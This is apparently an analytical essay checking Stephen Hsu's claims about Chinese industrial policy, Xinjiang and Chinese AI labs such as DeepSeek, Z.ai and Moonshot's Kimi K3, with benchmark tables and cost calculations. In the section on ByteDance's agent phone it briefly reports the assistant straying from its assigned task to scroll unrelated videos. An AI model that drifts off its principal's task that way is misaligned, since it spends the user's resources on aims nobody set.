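Lu Feng, a political economist at Peking University, argues that China should keep and expand every kind of manufacturing, whereas Western economists often tell it to build fewer factories and let its households consume more. Lu doesn't even think China makes too much steel. Chan, who helped introduce Lu's argument to English readers, described it to Hsu as "industrial maximalism." In Lu's view, a country that gives up an industry also loses the organizations and skills that let it enter the next one, and finance will push it to give up industries unless its government steps in.

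Hsu said this appeals to China because the Chinese dread falling behind in any critical field. He traced that dread to the decades when China was cut off from Western technology and to the Korean War, when General MacArthur urged the use of nuclear weapons against it. Chan added that the chip controls confirmed their fears, and compared them to a burglar breaking in after everyone had said it would never happen. In late 2025, in *Jian Lian on China's Industrial Policy and Global Strategy*, Hsu discussed how American sanctions had made Huawei a national champion. He expects China's push to continue for at least another decade.

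In January 2026 Hsu, speaking as a maximalist rather than for himself, told Wang that China is already in a quiet war with the West and can relax once it has won. Wang doubted that it would ever relax, because the Communist Party trains its leaders to see every day as a struggle for survival. He also objected to blaming foreigners for China's suffering. Tens of millions died under the party's own policies after 1949, and the one-child policy and the COVID lockdowns, which treated society as an engineering problem, later did great harm.

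Wang also argued that successful people in China don't feel safe. He said the party disciplined about a million officials in a year. It has also capped pay in finance and cracked down on technology companies, and many wealthy families send their children and money abroad. Hsu replied that he knows many people who would rather go back to China, and that losing 10% of its best people would matter much less than losing half.

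The two men agree on a lot. Wang thinks the export controls will make China more self-sufficient in the long run, that Chinese companies can invent as well as copy, and that a country can do good science without political freedom, though he thinks freedom helps. He objects mainly to the political system, so he does not challenge most of Lu's economic argument.

The economic objection is that somebody has to buy what these factories make. Chinese households consume only about 40% of GDP, compared with nearly 70% in the United States, and Lou said companies go abroad because they can't make money at home. China's trade surplus in goods passed $1 trillion in 2025. Lu's answer is that the rest of the world gets good, cheap products. But other governments want to keep their own factories for much the same reasons as Lu, so they have an incentive to block Chinese goods as the surplus grows.

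### Drones, cars and investment

Ogan complained to Hsu that his own government keeps Americans from buying the best drones and cars. He is mostly right about cars. The United States imposed a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024, and another rule bans Chinese software in connected cars starting with the 2027 model year. In December 2025 it also stopped approving new foreign-made drones, but stores could still sell models it had already approved. The Chinese drone maker DJI nevertheless listed its products as out of stock on its American website. Ogan took this as the company's revenge, which may be part of the reason, but DJI had earlier blamed American customs for holding up its shipments.

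Hsu thinks Washington's hostility to Huawei is largely about spying. He said Huawei's network equipment has no back doors for American intelligence agencies, though "maybe" it has them for China. In the same conversation, he called it "totally reasonable" for China to keep party members from using iPhones. By that logic, the United States can also reasonably worry about cameras in Chinese cars and drones, even if a tariff goes further than security requires.

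American investors face barriers from both governments. Hsu said he had never got a clear answer about whether American funds can't invest in Chinese startups or just prefer not to. Lou called it a gray area, and both explanations are partly right. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has barred Americans from some investments in Chinese chip, quantum computing and AI companies and required them to report some others, while much of the rest of the economy remains open. Even when a deal is legal, China's capital controls can make it hard to get the money out.

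China has its own reasons for keeping foreign investors away. Lou described the case of Manus, an AI startup whose Chinese team moved to Singapore, took money from the American venture firm Benchmark and sold the company to Meta, Facebook's owner. He said that Beijing didn't want to set a precedent for selling a top Chinese AI company to Americans, and that the deal was undone after investors had been paid. He believed that foreigners now need Chinese approval to invest in any Chinese AI company. This fits badly with the idea that Beijing leaves big decisions to founders, at least in AI.

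China also restricts its own companies' AI exports, though Hsu usually describes decoupling as something Washington does to China. In 2020 Beijing began requiring companies to get a license to export content-recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok by the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance. In October 2026 it drafted further export controls on AI.

Ogan hopes to profit from getting around some of these barriers. He told Hsu he was close to launching a fund through which Americans could buy stakes in private Chinese companies. He also said visitors to China realize they are "being lied to". His three years in Shenzhen make his account of the city worth hearing, but he also wants to sell listeners shares in companies there.

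### Two tests of Hsu's complaint about the press

In his 2024 trip report, Hsu said that the Economist, the Financial Times, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times misrepresent China as badly as he thinks the press misrepresents Gaza or Russia. He said that anyone who relies on them should be much less certain about China, and that travel videos on YouTube might be a better source. In 2026 he said that well-informed Americans still arrive in China expecting people to live in fear of the secret police, and that the country is more like Singapore than North Korea.

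But the same newspapers publish people who agree with him. Wang and Chan have both written about China's technological strength in the New York Times, and the Financial Times named *Breakneck* one of the best books of 2025. Hsu mentioned a Financial Times article which, as he remembered it, said almost no venture capital was being invested in China. Lou, who hadn't read it, said there was still domestic money, but agreed that foreign investors had pulled back and that Chinese startups have much less capital than American ones.

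**The size of the economy.** Hsu says that a dollar buys about twice as much in China as the exchange rate implies, and that the World Bank's adjustment for this, called purchasing power parity (PPP), makes China's economy about 1.5 times as large as America's. In 2024 China's GDP was about $18.7 trillion at market exchange rates and America's about $29.2 trillion, or 64% as much. With his factor of two,

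0.64 × 2 = 1.28.

The World Bank's PPP figures for 2024 put the ratio at about 1.3. So Hsu's factor of two is right, but his figure of 1.5 would require a factor of about 2.3. He also said the ratio could be as high as two if physical production counts for more than services. On some measures it is higher, since China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. But that compares industrial output and is not the PPP comparison he credited to the World Bank.

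Hsu is right that market exchange rates make China look smaller than it is. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the better guide to what China can buy at home, such as engineers' time, railways or warships. It's less useful for things China has to buy abroad, such as oil or foreign chipmaking machines, because their sellers want dollars or euros. Even at PPP, China's output per person is only about a third of America's.

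Hsu called the charge of genocide in Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, "ridiculous". Foreigners have cycled across the region from town to town, talking to Uyghurs and posting videos. Hsu argued that if a genocide were going on, people would be nervous and someone who spent a month there would notice.

The UN human rights office reached a very different conclusion in its August 2022 assessment of Xinjiang, which used Chinese laws, official statistics, satellite images and interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in detention facilities. The office found serious human rights violations and said that the arbitrary detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups may amount to crimes against humanity. It also found credible allegations of torture and forced birth control. In 2018 doctors in Xinjiang performed 243 sterilizations per 100,000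 people, compared with 32 in China as a whole. The region's birth rate fell by almost half between 2017 and 2019.

Travelers' videos are decent evidence against mass killing, which would be hard to hide from so many visitors. But the UN office didn't allege mass killing or use the word genocide. The US government did use the word in 2021, partly because of the forced birth control. Genocide doesn't require killing under the Genocide Convention, which also covers preventing births with the intent to destroy a group.

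A visitor can't see inside a prison, read a medical record or know who is missing from a town. Locals who fear punishment have good reason to tell a stranger with a camera that all is well. The mass detentions peaked between 2017 and 2019, and China said at the end of 2019 that everyone in its "training centers" had graduated. A cyclist who arrived in 2024 could have met friendly, relaxed people in every town without learning what had happened there five years earlier, or how many people were still in prison.

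## Chinese AI labs, from the 2024 dispute over an AGI race to Kimi K3

In November 2024, a few days after Hsu's solo episode from Shanghai, Gwern used it to argue that China wasn't racing the United States to AGI. In the thread, which Larks republished, Gwern read the "quiet confidence" Hsu had found in China as something like apathy. Gwern thought China's leaders cared more about chips, Taiwan and demographics, and that nobody there would spend a billion dollars on one training run without a clear signal from the top. Gwern expected China to be a fast follower, letting the Americans reach AGI first, then copying them and scaling up the result cheaply, as BYD has done to Tesla.

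Gwern argued against Americans who want to race to AGI. In Gwern's view, a side that races alone will probably win, but only by a year or two, and its success will prompt everyone else to race. Gwern asked these Americans what the winner would do with that lead, and doubted that they had an answer.

In the episode, Hsu said that China was "not going to fall way behind in the race for AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability) and that it had national plans to build data centers, power them and make the chips for them. He did not say that China had stayed out of the race. Gwern also cited Hsu's "mafia like" remark, but that was about academic science.

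Gwern's reading had some basis, since Hsu also said that China might not fully catch up and that the people he met weren't very worried. They would probably have worried more if they had expected AGI to arrive within a few years and decide the competition. So Gwern was probably right that they felt little urgency, but wrong to conclude that China wasn't investing.

A commenter, 1a3orn, pasted in the transcript and called Gwern a "somewhat lossy reflection" of Hsu. Hsu clarified, in remarks also included on Larks's page, that China pursues "very obvious wins", including AI, in a coordinated way, and that government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier. He added that top officials are less susceptible to "visionaries", by which he meant grifters. He and Gwern therefore agreed that China's leaders don't expect a sudden leap to superintelligence, but disagreed about whether they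 would spend heavily on AI anyway.

### What DeepSeek changed

The same month, Gwern set out what he called an "extreme bear case" in *The State of Chinese AI*. He guessed that China had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100 processors, but in small lots, so no single lab could gather enough to train a leading model. In his view, Chinese labs would keep copying Western models and would always be "just 6 months behind". He admitted that he didn't read Chinese and didn't hold the view very strongly.

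Two months later DeepSeek, a lab funded by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, which, like OpenAI's o1, reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the method and let anyone download the model. It had trained V3, the model R1 is built on, on 2,048 Nvidia chips, and put the cost of the final run at about $5.6 million, not counting salaries or earlier experiments. A lab could evidently get close to the frontier without the huge cluster Gwern had in mind.

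Gwern had given readers three tests to check later, and he did well on two of them:

- After six months, where did the result that everyone was rushing to imitate come from? R1 followed o1, but it was R1's published recipe that other labs copied, so this one went mostly against him.
- After twelve months, was the best AI data center in China? It was still in the United States.
- After eighteen months, was a Chinese model clearly better for the hardest tasks? It wasn't. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 60 that April and the best Chinese open models 54.

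In the 2025 LessWrong post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a critic complained that people on the forum had confidently underestimated China and wouldn't admit it. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who had publicized Gwern's thread, conceded that part of the thread had not held up and that DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI. But he argued that R1 had not advanced the frontier, and that companies can race without their government doing so. He would consider a government to be racing if, for example, it diverted large amounts of computing power to state projects.

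Gwern's argument that China is a fast follower has held up better than his argument about Chinese apathy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, also from 2025, described a Chinese plan to spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept models one or two years behind in the meantime, and get ahead by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. In the summer of 2026, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that the Chinese still see AI as a normal technology.

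### Inside Z.ai

Zixuan Li, the Z.ai director whom Hsu interviewed in #96, described his work in a way that fits Gwern's thesis quite well. They recorded the conversation in August 2025, on the day DeepSeek released V3.1. Li told Hsu that training a model follows standard procedures: read the papers, "see what everybody else is doing", run experiments and clean a lot of data. He contrasted this with the job of the researchers Meta was then hiring for as much as $100 million each, which was to work out what the next generation of models would look like. Z.ai had fewer researchers doing that kind of work.

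He said that Chinese labs were pursuing AGI but had no agreed definition of it. In his view, AGI had to include acting in the physical world, and it was "not near for us".

Li thought Huawei's chips worked well for inference (running finished models), at perhaps 80% of the level of Nvidia's. Training on them was still experimental. Nvidia chips for training were scarce, but Z.ai, a company of about 500 people, was limited by money before it was limited by supply. He thought the shortage mattered more to ByteDance and Alibaba, which could afford more chips.

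Half of Z.ai's models were proprietary in 2024. It opened more of them after DeepSeek's success, partly to get noticed abroad. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker earns little from it. Li guessed that Z.ai earned only 5% or 10% of what all providers made from its GLM models. But the other providers use their own chips to run the models, which helps a lab that is short of chips.

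Li also said that state support was limited and that Z.ai had to compete for it. That account is incomplete, because state-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had put money into the company, known in China as Zhipu, earlier that year. The United States had added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, accusing it of helping China's military. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China included an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

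### ByteDance's agent phone

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, doesn't release its best models openly, and Li thought foreigners underrated the company for that reason. In March 2026 Taylor Ogan showed Hsu a prototype ZTE phone on which ByteDance's Doubao assistant could operate apps by itself. Every morning Ogan's phone searched for snow reports from Xinjiang's ski areas, watching videos and reading the comments. When he asked it to hire someone to stand in line for him, it found and downloaded the right app, made an account and worked out how to place the order.

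The assistant asks before it spends money. It can also get off task, and Ogan once caught it scrolling through videos of pretty girls instead of videos of skiing. WeChat, China's main messaging app, blocked it within about 12 hours, and other apps followed. Ogan thought this was partly because advertisers don't want to pay for views by a machine.

Hsu noted that people in Silicon Valley were excited at the time about OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent control a computer, but few of them knew of a phone that already did this. He was right that the phone was ahead as a product. It is an example of the lead in applications predicted in Astral Codex Ten, which doesn't require a better model than the American ones. But few people had the phone, and an assistant without WeChat misses a large part of daily life in China.

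### Was Kimi K3 the best of the rest?

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding on Arena, a site where users vote on answers. Li had warned Hsu about such scores a year earlier, saying that some companies went wrong in 2024 by chasing Arena votes instead of making useful models.

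Soon after the release, Bohan Lou said in #118 that outside OpenAI and Anthropic, "probably all the best models are Chinese". Hsu agreed, having just said that Meta, Google and SpaceX couldn't seem to match the top three or four Chinese models.

Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) allows a check from the day after K3's release. It combines many tests into one index and also gives the average cost of a task. These are the best models of the six labs that scored above 50:

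| Model | Lab | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 57 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 51 | $0.26 |

K3 was indeed the best model from any other lab, and Google was not on the list. Grok came next, ahead of every Chinese model except K3, and Meta tied with Z.ai. Hsu was right about Google that week but wrong about SpaceX and Meta, since K3 was the only Chinese model that clearly beat theirs.

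Google's absence was brief. In April its Gemini 3.1 Pro had led the best Chinese open models by three points, evidently on an earlier version of the index. A chart that the programmer Simon Willison described around August already showed Gemini 3.6 Flash above 50. By November 2026 Google had released Gemini 4, and the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models were still Chinese, but they were some months behind, so Lou's claim no longer held.

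K3 also did worse in cybersecurity than its overall score suggests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, included a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never took full control, while the best models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' capabilities.

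### What distillation can and can't explain

American labs say Chinese labs catch up partly by distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. According to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), nearly all major US labs have reported Chinese distillation of their models. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

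Lou doubted that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, because K3 came out too soon afterwards. The gap was only five weeks. That is a good argument about Fable 5, but Moonshot could still have distilled older Claude and GPT models. Li told Hsu that Z.ai had tried to replicate the steps taken by Manus, an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude, and had trained its own model on them.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cybersecurity. This is plausible because a lab can only copy what the stronger model outputs, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against writing exploits. It's also possible that Moonshot put less work into cybersecurity.

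Hsu argued that even if distillation helped Chinese labs catch up, it can't explain why their models are cheap to train and run, because that comes from their architecture. His reasoning is sound, since a model trained on another model's text outputs can learn how to answer from them, but not how the other model does its calculations. DeepSeek designed and published its own architecture, and Li confirmed that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had borrowed a lot from it.

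Hsu's main example was the way models store earlier text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, both lists of numbers. To choose the next token, it computes a query, compares this with all the earlier keys, and takes an average of the values in which the best matches count most:

weight of an earlier token ∝ exp(query · key ÷ √length of the key).

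A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that point, so they stay the same as the text grows. The model can store them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. The trouble is that the cache gets very large. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 126 layers with 8 sets of keys and values each, 128 numbers per list and 2 bytes per number. For each token it stores

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 516 kilobytes.

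DeepSeek's V3 instead compresses what it needs from each token into 512 numbers per layer, from which it can recover the keys and values, and adds 64 numbers for the token's position. With 61 layers, that comes to

61 × 576 × 2 bytes ≈ 70 kilobytes,

about a seventh as much. For a code base of 100,000 tokens, the cache shrinks from 52 gigabytes to 7, so the same chips can serve more users at once.

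DeepSeek's saving is real, but American labs also use key-value caches and have given discounts for repeated text since 2024. Hsu was wrong to say that they bill programmers for the whole code base each time it goes into the prompt, while Chinese models can fetch it from a cache. In 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens of new input for Claude Sonnet 4, $3.75 to store text in the cache and $0.30 to read it back. Sending 100,000 tokens twenty times would cost $6 at the full price, but about $0.95 with caching if the requests come close together. OpenAI took 90% off repeated input for GPT-5. Hsu also overstated what a cache does, because the model still has to compare each new token with the stored ones.

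The price evidence for a Chinese cost advantage is mixed. K3 cost a third as much per task as Claude Fable 5, but only 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol and three times as much as Grok 4.5. K3 also needs many steps, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it took about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5 on long office tasks, partly because Moonshot's own service was slow.

DeepSeek is a better example for Hsu. On the chart Willison described, its V4 Flash scored 50 at about 3 cents per task. In July the cheapest model at that level had been OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at 21 cents. But DeepSeek's low price may not reflect low costs, since Li had told Hsu that the company doesn't have to worry about making money. American labs keep their architectures secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from better design. Astral Codex Ten found no strong evidence in 2025 that DeepSeek or Kimi K2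 used computing power more efficiently than American models.

### Compute and the 2023 forecast

In #118, Hsu called the shortage of computing power ("compute") the main limit on Chinese labs. He also said that if Chinese labs had as much compute and money as American labs, they would "probably surpass" them.

Estimates of how far behind they are vary with the test:

- Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported the US government's overall estimate for DeepSeek's model of April 2026.
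- Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported the British institute's finding that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025.
- Schneider told the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese models were five or six months behind after K3. He said the gap had been 18 months when ChatGPT came out.

The gap in compute is much larger. Schneider's team estimated that the rest of the world had access to 10 or 12 times as much as China. By Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb, a tenfold difference should put China one or two years behind, so Chinese labs are doing better than their compute alone would predict.

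That supports Hsu's high opinion of them, but it doesn't show that they would lead if they had equal resources. A follower needs fewer failed experiments because it knows which ideas worked and can train on the leader's outputs. If it took the lead, it would lose both advantages and need more of the researchers that Li said Z.ai lacked. Lou himself told Hsu that many of the big algorithmic breakthroughs still come from the United States. Critics and admirers of me-too labs disagree about whether Hsu's "probably" is too strong or too weak, and the record so far can't settle the question.

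Schneider pointed out that training a model takes much less compute than serving it to customers, so the shortage hurts Chinese labs more as businesses than as researchers. Open weights partly solve this problem, because American companies run the models on their own servers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported from the House investigation that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought replacing one could take six months. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) gave Cursor's owner as a third example of an American company using Chinese models.

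The committees admitted that no American open model offered the same mix of price and performance. So Chinese models are good enough for a lot of ordinary business, as Hsu says. But Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the developers nothing, and labs that give their models away have less money to buy chips.

Hsu's view in 2026 is hard to reconcile with what he expected in 2023. He told TP Huang in Manifold #44 that if SMIC could make 7-nanometer chips at sufficient scale, Chinese AI research would continue "pretty much unhampered". He thought the export controls might hurt for a year or two but didn't expect them to work beyond that.

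Three years later, SMIC still can't make nearly enough AI chips, so the condition in Hsu's forecast hasn't been met and the forecast isn't strictly wrong. But Hsu had treated the condition as likely, and Chinese labs instead kept going largely with American chips. Astral Codex Ten cited projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much with it. By those numbers, smuggled chips would make up about two-thirds of the compute China added (1 − 10/31 ≈ 0.68).

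Hsu correctly predicted that the controls wouldn't keep Chinese labs far behind, and the labs are closer to the frontier now than when he made the forecast. He was wrong to expect the chip shortage to pass within two years, and he now says it is the labs' biggest problem.
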